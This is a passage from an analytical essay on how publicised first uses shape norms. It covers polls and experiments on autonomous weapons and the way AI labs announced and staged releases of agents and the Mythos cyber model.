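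| Country | Analysing satellite images | Suggesting attacks | Destroying enemy units without human intervention | Agreement that machines should never decide about life and death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
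| Italy | 5.19 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

Only the British average for the autonomous system falls below 4, the middle of the scale. Yet people in all nine countries agreed strongly that machines should never make such decisions. Many respondents probably endorsed this rule and then rated a system that breaks it as fairly appropriate. The description may have raised their ratings, since it concerned a defence system and enemy units on a battlefield. News of a first use also presents people with a particular case, so their support for a general rule may be a poor predictor of their reaction.

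The averages probably overstate acceptance somewhat, because people with stronger objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to give no rating. The share of people who said they could not assess the military uses ranged from about 7% in China to 29% in France. Comparisons between countries are also approximate, because people in each may use the scale differently.

General views of AI predicted the ratings better than anything else the researchers measured. People who scored one point higher on a seven-point scale of how much they thought AI benefits society rated the six military uses 0.45 points higher on average, other things being equal. People who scored one point higher on hawkishness, meaning willingness to use military force, rated them 0.17 points higher. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to the average of all six ratings, but it lowered the rating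 of the autonomous lethal system.

Unexpectedly, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may consider AI too dangerous to leave to their country's enemies. Another possibility is that people who know more about AI see both more benefits and more risks.

If people judge AI weapons partly by their general view of AI, a useful chatbot could do more to make military AI acceptable than any news of its use in war. That would fit the account in which norms change through routine use, without a publicised first use. But Jungherr and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they cannot show that a change in one view would change the other.

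### Why polls seem to disagree

Earlier polls found more opposition. According to Amnesty International, 56% of respondents in 23 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons in January 2017. In Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 61% were opposed and 22% in favour. By December 2020, 62% of respondents in 28 countries were opposed, 21% were in favour and 17% were unsure, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the 2020 poll and may have influenced which questions Ipsos asked.

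In the 26-country poll, 60% of Chinese respondents opposed these weapons. In 2026, Chinese respondents gave the autonomous defence system an average rating of almost 5 out of 7. Opinion in China may have changed, but the difference could also come from the questions. Ipsos asked about "lethal autonomous weapons systems in war", a phrase that makes people think of killing before defence.

American polls from 2025 and 2026 seem to contradict each other even more. In summer 2025, CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, gave Americans a briefing and arguments from both sides, then found that 74% wanted their government to work towards a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Yet 71% of Americans told ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, that the United States should research and develop AI-controlled weapons even if it chose not to deploy them. Asked to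 choose a policy, 21% wanted to develop and deploy the weapons, 49% wanted research without deployment, and 13% opposed any research.

These answers are compatible if people care about what other countries do. A treaty would also restrain America's rivals, whereas a unilateral halt to research would not. An American could therefore support a ban for everyone but want the weapons in reserve if there isn't one. Bicchieri considers this kind of conditional preference essential to a norm. Many governments took a similar position when they ratified the 1925 ban on gas.

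### What a rival's conduct changes

In spring 2025, Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults about AI-enabled autonomous weapons. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 39% supported American development of these weapons and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries developed them first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. Strong support rose by 13 points, to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, so the shift went beyond a few undecided people.

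But Gallup asked about developing these weapons, not using them. A person can want the army to own a weapon without wanting the army to use it first, or at all. The ITIF results suggest a large difference between the two, since far more Americans would support researching these weapons than deploying them. Gallup's 53% therefore doesn't show that most Americans would accept an autonomous attack once another country had carried one out.

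The effect has stayed about the same size. In a 2018 American poll, support for developing AI for warfare rose 15 points, from 30% to 45%, if adversaries were developing it. The increase in 2025 was 14 points, although starting support was higher and the wording differed.

In a 2015 online experiment, the political scientist Michael Horowitz gave different respondents different descriptions of autonomous weapons. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that support was 61% when the weapons would protect American soldiers and were more effective than the alternatives, and 41% when they were for attack and no more effective. Support also rose when other countries or violent groups were developing them.

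Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons, criticised Horowitz's experiment in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). She argued that Horowitz had asked people to assume the benefits and had never asked them to imagine robots malfunctioning or killing civilians. She also distinguished what people consider right from what they will tolerate when an expert tells them it is useful. Among participants given no extra information, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure, which was close to her own result.

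Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that Carpenter had already established public opposition and that he had tested its limits. Some of his respondents had in fact read that the weapons were no more effective than others. He added that people know little about the subject, so their opinions depend on how politicians and campaigners present it. Answers to a neutral question are also hard to interpret, he argued, because someone who says no may object to weapons in general rather than to autonomy.

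Horowitz's method is more relevant to research on first uses, because people always hear of a first use through some description of it. But Carpenter's criticism implies that such research would also have to test competing descriptions together. A Ukrainian brigade stresses that none of its soldiers died, while a campaigner may stress that a machine could mistake a child for a soldier. An experiment that uses only the brigade's description can show how much support could rise, but not whether it would rise after coverage that included both.

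A newer experiment comes closer to testing the effect of a first use. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *AI on the Battlefield?*, surveyed 2,500 Americans and told some of them that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. This raised support for the weapons, whether those countries were rivals or allies. The researchers conclude that concern about security can override opposition to a weapon people regard as taboo.

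The result for allies suggests that fear may not be the whole explanation. An ally's new weapon poses little threat, but it shows that a friendly and perhaps respected government considers the weapon acceptable. Respondents may also have taken an ally's interest as a sign that the weapon works, or that a common enemy was building one. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask respondents why they thought the ally wanted the weapon and whether they thought other people approved of it.

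Information about competition from other countries did not reduce support for international limits. A first step by a rival could therefore increase demand for the weapon without reducing support for a treaty. This again fits the idea that people want either everyone or no one to have the weapon.

### Beliefs about mistakes

People may also accept a weapon because they come to think it makes fewer errors. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-mandated force fighting insurgents in Nigeria. The commander could attack a suspected training camp with a drone whose pilot chose the target or with one whose software chose it. Respondents said which drone they preferred.

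Among people who received no information about errors, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. Their reluctance had much to do with their assumption that it was more likely to misidentify its target. A separate group of 300 people, who also received no figures, guessed that this risk was 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted drone.

When the researchers told people that the autonomous and piloted drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds of choosing the autonomous one doubled. When they said the piloted drone was slightly more error-prone, the odds rose another tenfold. Starting from 7%, these increases imply that about 13% and then about 60% chose the autonomous drone. A much larger advantage in accuracy had no clear further effect, so some people seem to have objected for reasons other than accuracy.

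Accountability affected people's preferences less than the debate about autonomous weapons suggests. Most people in another survey by the same researchers thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally or morally responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous drone. But this belief did not predict which drone they preferred, and telling respondents that officers would be held accountable for unlawful killings had no measurable effect.

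The findings about errors apply outside the United States too. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Overall support was highest in China.

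A publicised first could change opinion in this way if it changed what people believed about errors. But the experiment gave respondents an error rate, which a single success cannot provide. News that robots took a position without losing a soldier does not show how often similar robots fail or whom they hit when they do. Readers might still treat the success as evidence of reliability, as people did with the birth of one healthy IVF baby in 1978. A publicised mistake could have the opposite effect, especially since psychologists have found that people forgive human errors more readily than machine errors.

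### Familiarity and delegation

People might also come to accept AI simply by getting used to it. In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) asked 1,000 Americans in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 to rate their support for self-driving vehicles, surgery by machines, autonomous weapons and automated cyber defence on a scale from 1 to 4.

For 2020, the researchers also scored each person's familiarity with AI from 0 to 5, based on their use of AI at home or work, their use of automated film and music suggestions, and their answers to two factual questions. The last column shows how much more support they estimated among people scoring 5 than among people scoring 0, after adjusting for age, education, party and other characteristics.

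| Use of AI | Average support, 2018 | Average support, 2020 | Higher support with high familiarity, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | 2.57 | 2.36 | 6% |
| Surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 | 10% |
| Vehicles | 2.35 | 2.41 | 9% |
| Weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 | No significant difference |

People who were more familiar with AI were more supportive of every use except weapons. The researchers expected this exception, because people who use AI at work have no experience of AI-controlled weapons, and most know them only from films and news stories. Support was more closely linked to using AI than to knowing about it. People who answered the factual questions correctly were no more supportive than others, though the questions may have been too hard to be a good test.

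The comparison over time gives little sign that familiarity alone makes weapons acceptable. Support for them fell slightly over two years in which most Americans had no new experience of them. Familiarity with AI has since increased. In June 2026, 68% of American adults told Gallup they were very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% in 2025. If the pattern from 2020 still holds, this should raise acceptance of agents and vehicles more than acceptance of weapons. But Jungherr and colleagues found that people who see AI as beneficial are more willing to accept even the lethal system, so the pattern may have changed now that many more people use AI.

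Horowitz and colleagues also examined whether people more readily accept a machine for a task they already delegate to others. Support for self-driving vehicles was 42% among people who had never used a ride-sharing app and above 60% among those who had, however often they used one. Part of this gap could reflect the kind of people who use such apps, but it remained large after the researchers controlled for age, education and familiarity with AI. Delegation does not fully explain acceptance, because people were no keener on automated surgery than on self-driving cars, although surgery is always delegated.

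Shopping by AI agents is more like driving than surgery, because people shop often, can take back control, and in many cases already leave some of the shopping to someone else. If the findings on vehicles carry over, people who let a relative do the shopping or have a service choose their groceries should accept a purchasing agent sooner than people who compare every price themselves. News of a first purchase would then matter most to those who already delegate, because they have less control to give up.

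People may also approve of agents for others before they want one themselves. Horowitz and colleagues found that support for autonomous vehicles and surgery as public policy was higher than willingness to use them. For autonomous weapons, however, average support was lower in general (2.03) than for use in a mission of high importance to national security (2.31). Researchers studying agents that spend money should therefore ask separately whether banks should allow them and whether respondents would give one access to an account. Asking only the first question could lead researchers to greatly overestimate how many customers would use them.

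### Nuclear weapons after 1945

All these surveys cover a few years at most. Polls on the atomic bombing of Japan, a first use that almost everyone has heard of, cover a much longer period. In August 1945, 85% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of the bombing of Japanese cities. By 2015, 56% told the Pew Research Center that it had been justified. Approving of an act is not quite the same as calling it justified, but the difference in wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

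The public strongly approved of the first use of nuclear weapons, but no government has used one in war since 1945. A researcher who relied on the 1945 poll might have predicted that atomic bombing would become as ordinary as other bombing of cities. The poll measured approval of an attack on a hated enemy at the end of a long war, which predicted poorly what people would accept later.

Disapproval of a past attack may not prevent support for a new one, either. The political scientists Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this by asking Americans about a hypothetical strike on a target in Syria. In one version, a nuclear strike was twice as likely as a conventional one to destroy the target, but would kill 25,000 civilians instead of 100. Even so, 39% preferred the nuclear strike, and 52% would have approved of it. The researchers concluded that aversion to nuclear weapons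 themselves was weak.

Many of those who did object feared that an American nuclear strike could set a precedent and encourage others to use nuclear weapons later. Gallup's results on AI weapons suggest that this fear is reasonable, at least for development, because people who hear that another country has developed such weapons become more willing for their own country to do so.

Other experiments have found a stronger aversion. According to Duck of Minerva, Brian Rathbun and Rachel Stein found that support for a nuclear strike depended greatly on how many civilians it would kill. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* describes an experiment by David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin that varied the expected civilian deaths, the chance of success and the type of weapon. Americans preferred strikes that killed fewer civilians, even if those strikes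 were somewhat less likely to succeed. The type of weapon also affected their choice when deaths and effectiveness were the same. Some of the objection is therefore to the weapon itself, and better performance would not necessarily remove it.

### What people conceal

Polls can also miss support that people are ashamed to admit. A list experiment tries to detect it without asking anyone directly whether they hold the view. People in one group read, say, four ordinary statements and report only how many they agree with. People in another group do the same with those four statements and a fifth, sensitive one. Because people are assigned to the groups at random, the difference between the two average counts estimates the share who agree with the fifth statement.

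In an invented example, people who read four statements agree with 2.1 of them on average, and people who read the same four plus a sensitive one agree with 2.4. The difference of 0.3 implies that 30% agree with the sensitive statement. If only 20% say so when asked directly, about 10% of the public is hiding its view. The method protects individuals' privacy, but it needs large samples because answers to the other statements add random variation.

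List experiments have found that some people who would accept the use of chemical weapons do not say so when a researcher asks them openly. A long-standing rule can therefore look more secure in an ordinary poll than it is, a situation Kuran and Sunstein describe. But the rule still has some force, since people wouldn't hide a view they thought everyone would accept.

People may conceal their views from pollsters, which affects how to interpret any poll taken after a first use of AI. Suppose open support for autonomous weapons rose by ten points after a government used one, but a list experiment, which hides individual answers, gave the same estimate before and after. The event would then have changed what people felt able to say but not what they privately thought.

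### Why these studies don't isolate a publicised first

The experiments described so far asked people to imagine a condition or gave them a piece of information. None measured opinion before and after a real first use. Respondents gave the information their full attention for a minute or two, whereas someone who sees a headline may forget it by the evening or may read it alongside a denial. A hypothetical case also leaves out other people's reactions, which seem to have mattered after the American court rulings on marriage and abortion.

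The questions about rivals are also hard to interpret. People who hear that China is building a weapon learn both that Americans may be in danger and that a major government thinks the weapon is acceptable, and either could raise support. The results on weapons may not apply to purchases by AI agents, which involve no such threat. A bank's customers, for example, are unlikely to be frightened by a competitor's success, even if the bank might be.

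Most of the surveys also measured respondents' own views, and few measured what respondents believed others thought, which is what changed after the marriage ruling.

In CISSM's surveys, support for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons fell from 81% in 2024 to 74% in 2025. The 2025 survey began on 30 July, three weeks after Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its robots. The surveys don't establish that this announcement made autonomous weapons more acceptable. Support could have fallen at any time between the two surveys, many respondents had probably never heard of the brigade, and other events that year could have changed their views.

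### A study that could isolate the effect

To measure how a first use affects public opinion, a researcher needs to estimate how opinion would have changed without it. One way is to track opinion about a similar use of AI that had no publicised first in the same period. Other events, such as the release of a better model or a scandal at an AI company, should affect opinion about both uses, so the difference between the two changes is an estimate of the first use's effect. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

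Let A be the share of people who accept the use that had a publicised first, and B the share who accept the comparison use. Let 0 stand for the survey before the event and 1 for the survey after it. The estimated effect is:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

In this invented example, a bank announces the first AI agent to pay a customer's household bills. The comparison is with an agent that files a tax return.

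| Invented figures | Accept it before | Accept it after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays household bills | 30% | 41% | +11 points |
| Agent files a tax return | 28% | 34% | +6 points |

Acceptance rose by 11 points after the announcement, but acceptance of tax-filing agents rose by 6 points without one. The estimated effect of the announcement is therefore 11 − 6 = 5 points.

This estimate combines four percentages, each with a sampling error. If 2,000 different people answered each question in each survey, the margin of error would be about 4 points either way, and the true effect could be anywhere from roughly 1 to 9 points. With 1,000 people per question, the number that Jungherr and colleagues surveyed in each country, the margin would be nearly 6 points, and researchers could not rule out that the announcement had no effect. Interviewing the same people both times would usually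 reduce the margin, although the first interview may make people pay more attention to the news.

The estimate depends on the assumption that opinion about both uses would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers can partly check this by surveying people several times before the announcement. If acceptance of the two uses had risen together for a year and then diverged in the week of the announcement, the announcement would be a likely cause. If acceptance of bill-paying agents had already been rising faster, some or all of the 5 points would have occurred without the announcement.

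The comparison use must also be similar enough to follow the same trend, but different enough that the news doesn't affect it. In the invented example, people who read about the bill-paying agent might become more relaxed about tax returns too. If this accounted for 3 of the 6 points, only 3 of the 11 points for bill-paying would have happened anyway. The true effect would then be 8 points, but the formula would give 5. Adding a more distant use, such as AI that reads medical scans, would help detect this problem.

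Nobody knows in advance which reported firsts will become famous, so the surveys would have to run continuously and cover a dozen or so uses that seem likely to produce one. But companies do know when they will make an announcement. Mastercard's series of national firsts would have suited such a study well, because the same event took place in Australia in January 2026 and in Singapore in March. In February, researchers could have compared Australians with Singaporeans without studying a second use of AI. If opinion hadn't changed, they would still have had to ask how many Australians had noticed the announcement.

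The study should therefore ask people whether they have heard of the event and what they think happened. Comparing those who had heard with those who had not would be misleading by itself, since people who follow technology news probably like technology more to begin with. To address this, the survey could include a small experiment in which the researcher tells a random half of the people who had not heard about the event. Some of them could read only that robots captured soldiers, and others could also read that operators steered the robots by remote control. If only the first version raised acceptance, the increase would depend on leaving out the remote control, as headlines do.

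Surveys should ask about private attitudes, the injunctive norm and thresholds, since a first use could change one without the others. A list experiment in each round would show whether people had begun to speak more openly. The surveys should continue for at least a year after the first use, because opinion of the 1945 bombings eventually moved far from where it began.

Jungherr and colleagues' survey could serve as the first part of such a study, because they finished collecting answers six weeks before President Zelensky announced, on 13 April 2026, that unmanned systems alone had taken a Russian position. Repeating their questions in the same countries would give a measurement after the event, with the analysis of satellite images as a possible comparison. This would not isolate the announcement's effect, because the brigade's similar claim was already nine months old, and the reported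 use of AI to select targets in American air strikes on Iran that year could also have changed opinion. The survey's question also describes a system that acts without human intervention, whereas people were probably steering the machines in Ukraine. Greater acceptance of that system could mean that people had heard an exaggerated version of the story, so a repeat survey would need to include a question about who they thought was in control.

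## How AI laboratories announce new kinds of autonomy

The company that announces a first use decides how to describe it, whereas researchers can only measure its effect on public opinion. When an AI laboratory launches a system that does more on its own, it reports what the system can do and also signals that allowing this is acceptable. If a company with a reputation for caution lets software spend a customer's money, other companies may conclude that a responsible developer is allowed to do that.

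Laboratories seem to know that their announcements both report what a system can do and present its use as acceptable. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) says the company was working with firms such as Uber and Instacart so that its new browsing agent would meet real needs "while respecting established norms". In June 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 as a model it had "made safe for general use". Calling a model "safe" is partly a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, so outsiders cannot check it the way they can check a test score.

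### GPT-2 and staged release

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019, could only write text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive writing on a large scale, so it withheld the full model and published a much smaller one. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called this decision an "experiment" and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It also wanted researchers to discuss when to publish AI models and when to withhold them. OpenAI was acting as a norm entrepreneur by promoting caution.

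OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time and published the full model after nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explains that the gaps between releases left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Another group found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused it.

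According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the full model, some of which also chose a staged release. Two graduate students with no background in language models replicated it in August, six months after the announcement. By the time OpenAI published the full version, others had released larger models. OpenAI still continued its staged release to give later developers a test case.

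The lack of misuse does not settle whether withholding GPT-2 was wise, because the delay may have helped or the model may never have been very dangerous. Researchers disagreed at the time. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, while *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release without claiming to know the right answer.

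### Agents that click and buy

On 22 October 2024 Anthropic launched "computer use", which let its Claude model view screenshots, move the cursor, click and type. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) described Claude 3.5 Sonnet as "the first frontier AI model to offer computer use in public beta". This claim covers only frontier models in public beta, so it could be true even if less advanced models or private trials had offered computer use earlier.

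Anthropic was frank about how badly Claude's computer use worked. Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks in a standard test, about twice the score of the next-best system, but people usually manage 70–75%. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* reports that Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage, and on another occasion left a coding demonstration to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

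Anthropic argued that it was better to release the ability to control a computer while its models posed little risk of catastrophe, so that problems would appear before the stakes were too high. That is a good reason to be open about a weak system. But people who get used to giving a clumsy, seemingly harmless agent control of their computer may keep giving it to later models that can do much more damage.

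Competitors launched agents quickly. ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* (2025) reports that Google and Microsoft both offered early versions of agents by the end of 2024. OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025, three months after Anthropic released computer use. Willison (2025), in *Introducing Operator*, found its interface very similar to Anthropic's demonstration.

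However, OpenAI was probably already working on such a product, since three months is a short time to build one from nothing. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) describes AI firms as racing to release agents that year. They may all have been responding to better models rather than to one another. Anthropic's launch may have influenced what Operator looked like more than whether OpenAI built it.

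After Operator, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and Instant Checkout, a shopping feature, in September. The table shows what each launch allowed.

| Launch | Who could use it | Human role in purchases or other sensitive tasks | Other stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, October 2024 | Developers | Advice to keep a person involved in sensitive tasks | Anthropic steered Claude away from posting on social media and using government websites |
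| Operator, January 2025 | US subscribers paying $200 a month | User enters payment details and approves the order | Declines bank transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as those on job applications |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Pro, Plus and Team subscribers, except in the European Economic Area and Switzerland | Agent asks permission before buying | Refuses bank transfers; user must watch while it sends email |
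| Instant Checkout, September 2025 | US users, including those on the free plan | User confirms each step | One item at a time; each payment authorisation covers a specific amount and seller |

The advice about sensitive tasks comes from Anthropic's technical description of the model, which Willison quotes.

In eight months, OpenAI expanded purchases through ChatGPT from a small group of subscribers to anyone in the United States with an account, but it still required the user to approve each one. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) says near the end that the company would "adjust the amount of oversight required from the user" over time. It does not specify what evidence would justify requiring less. That remark is more informative about norms than the test scores above it, because it prepares users for a change in oversight based on practice.

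The same post called the launch "the first time users can ask ChatGPT to take actions on the web". For six months, OpenAI's customers had already been asking its Operator agent to do this. The claim may still be literally true, because Operator had its own website.

OpenAI tried to make Instant Checkout easy to imitate. Its *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) announced that shoppers could buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the chat, and that any shop or developer could use the underlying technology for free. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there* reports that only about a dozen of the millions of merchants on Shopify, an online shopping platform, were selling this way. According to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026), Walmart's shoppers were a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as when ChatGPT sent them to Walmart's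 website.

By March 2026 OpenAI had moved purchases to its partners' apps. It told Retail Gazette that the first version had not been flexible enough (*OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms*, 2026). None of these reports suggests that shoppers thought the feature was improper. A publicised first use can fail to spread because it doesn't work well, even when the company has 700 million weekly users.

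Companies still respond to each other's launches. In October 2026, a news item in MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) described Anthropic's new "proactive" agent, Claude Duet, as the company's response to similar agents from Meta and OpenAI.

### A model that Anthropic held back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and building exploits for them. At first, Anthropic gave it only to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use it only for cybersecurity.

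Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that the model found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all of them "entirely autonomously, without any human steering". It also says that Anthropic used the model to look for flaws, so people at least set it the task. It does not say who chose which programs to examine.

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a 24-hour review before the company allowed widespread internal use, its first such review. According to the report, Anthropic's written policy on catastrophic risks did not require it to restrict the model, so the company was using its own judgement. It also invited other AI firms to help set standards for the industry, and so offered its restraint as an example, much as OpenAI had done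 with GPT-2. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary.

Anthropic loosened the restriction within weeks. On 2 June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic executive, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its guardrails.

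This followed the plan Anthropic had described in April, when it said that it did not intend to release Mythos Preview itself but wanted to make equally capable models widely available once it had better safeguards. Still, a rival could take two different precedents from these nine weeks: that a developer should hold back a dangerous model, and that the developer may decide for itself when the danger is under control.

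### Was Mythos Preview a leap?

Anthropic said that its Mythos model demonstrated "a leap" in finding and exploiting flaws. The research group Epoch AI checked this claim against public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found good support for only half of it.

Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen exploit tests into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. At the trend's pace, a model this good would have arrived in about November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend.

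The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and much more searching will find more flaws even with the same tool. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Curl is an extreme case, because several AI tools had reportedly already searched it. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in judging which flaws were real and serious.

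*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, based on direct tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, also found a step up in a field that was already improving fast.

Neither evaluation settles whether people steered the model. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that the role of humans was unclear. Restricted release makes this problem worse, because most of the people who can check the claim are the developer's partners. Wiblin made an explainer video about the model within days of its launch. Later, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at 50%.

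How people describe the advance affects which norm seems sensible. Anthropic could control the danger by withholding Mythos Preview if the model was a leap that nobody else could match, but if it was seven months early, withholding it gave software makers a few months to repair their programs. Anthropic said that such abilities would soon spread, so "seven months early" fits both the evidence and the company's own reasoning better than "leap" does.

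### GPT-5.6 and the US government

OpenAI began its own restricted release on 26 June 2026, less than three months after Anthropic's. The US government had intervened in between, so the close timing is not enough to conclude that OpenAI was imitating Anthropic.

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. An executive order had recently rejected any "mandatory governmental licensing" of new models. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argues that this promise means nothing if officials can restrict a model as soon as it alarms them. It also quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein,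 who thinks the government had at least a plausible legal basis, probably a 2018 law on export controls.

According to Gizmodo, OpenAI had been discussing the release of GPT-5.6 with officials for weeks when it presented a plan to release the model in stages. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and advised against even a staged release until other agencies had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to offer the model only to partners approved by the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI confirmed the government had to clear each customer.

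The best evidence that OpenAI imitated Anthropic is that it planned a staged release before Lutnick called. But OpenAI had already released GPT-2 in stages, so it did not need Anthropic to give it the idea. It also had little freedom in the choice, because it made the plan after weeks of talks with officials and within two weeks of seeing the government force a competitor's models offline.

The evidence for state pressure is much stronger. Anthropic had chosen its own partners in April, whereas OpenAI needed the government's approval for each customer. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* quotes a statement in which OpenAI complained that limited access "keeps the best tools from users" and called the measure a short-term step. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that on 7 July the government gave permission and OpenAI announced a public launch for two days later. A company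 copying Anthropic's caution would probably have set its own test for ending the restriction.

Anthropic's example may still have mattered indirectly, though none of the reports establishes that officials had it in mind. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview gave officials a reason to worry about the next powerful model, and Project Glasswing had given them an example of a limited release.

Axios reported that the government's request was also a first, because the US government had never before asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. But Transformer cites an official who said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause its latest models. If that attempt came before those models launched, OpenAI was only the first company to agree to such a request.

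Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the request settled whether the government had singled out Anthropic or was creating a policy for the whole industry. In October the legal publication Lawfare also described the result as de facto licensing. But David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that restricting access would undermine America's strategy for winning the AI race.

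OpenAI's public complaint made it harder for officials to treat its compliance as agreement. But OpenAI also said it was working with the government on "a repeatable process for future model releases", so it seems to have opposed this restriction more than government review in general.

### Whether to publicise a first use

The argument for publicity is that people can't check, prepare for or object to something they don't know about. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Epoch AI could test the company's claims, and software makers knew they had to repair their programs faster. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Some of this could have happened in private, but programmers outside the partnership would have had no warning.

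The argument against announcing a new kind of autonomy is that rivals learn what is possible and may conclude that it is acceptable. GPT-2 is the clearest evidence that rivals learn what is possible, because people had to know about the model before they could try to replicate it. OpenAI expected them to try and thought that withholding the model would at first limit how many groups could succeed, but it still published a technical paper. There is weaker evidence that publicity hurries companies that are already competing, as the launches after computer use show. No study has measured whether any of these announcements changed what people consider acceptable.

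In the Second World War, officers helped preserve the ban on poison gas by keeping quiet about breaches of it, but both sides wanted to keep that ban. An AI company that hides a new use is usually acting where no clear rule exists, so its silence prevents people from asking for one. Meanwhile its staff get used to the practice, as American missile crews did. Anthropic's employees worked for six weeks with a model that the company considered too dangerous to release, and in that time Anthropic found problems in its own safety processes. Outsiders could not discuss the model's use or the safety problems until April.

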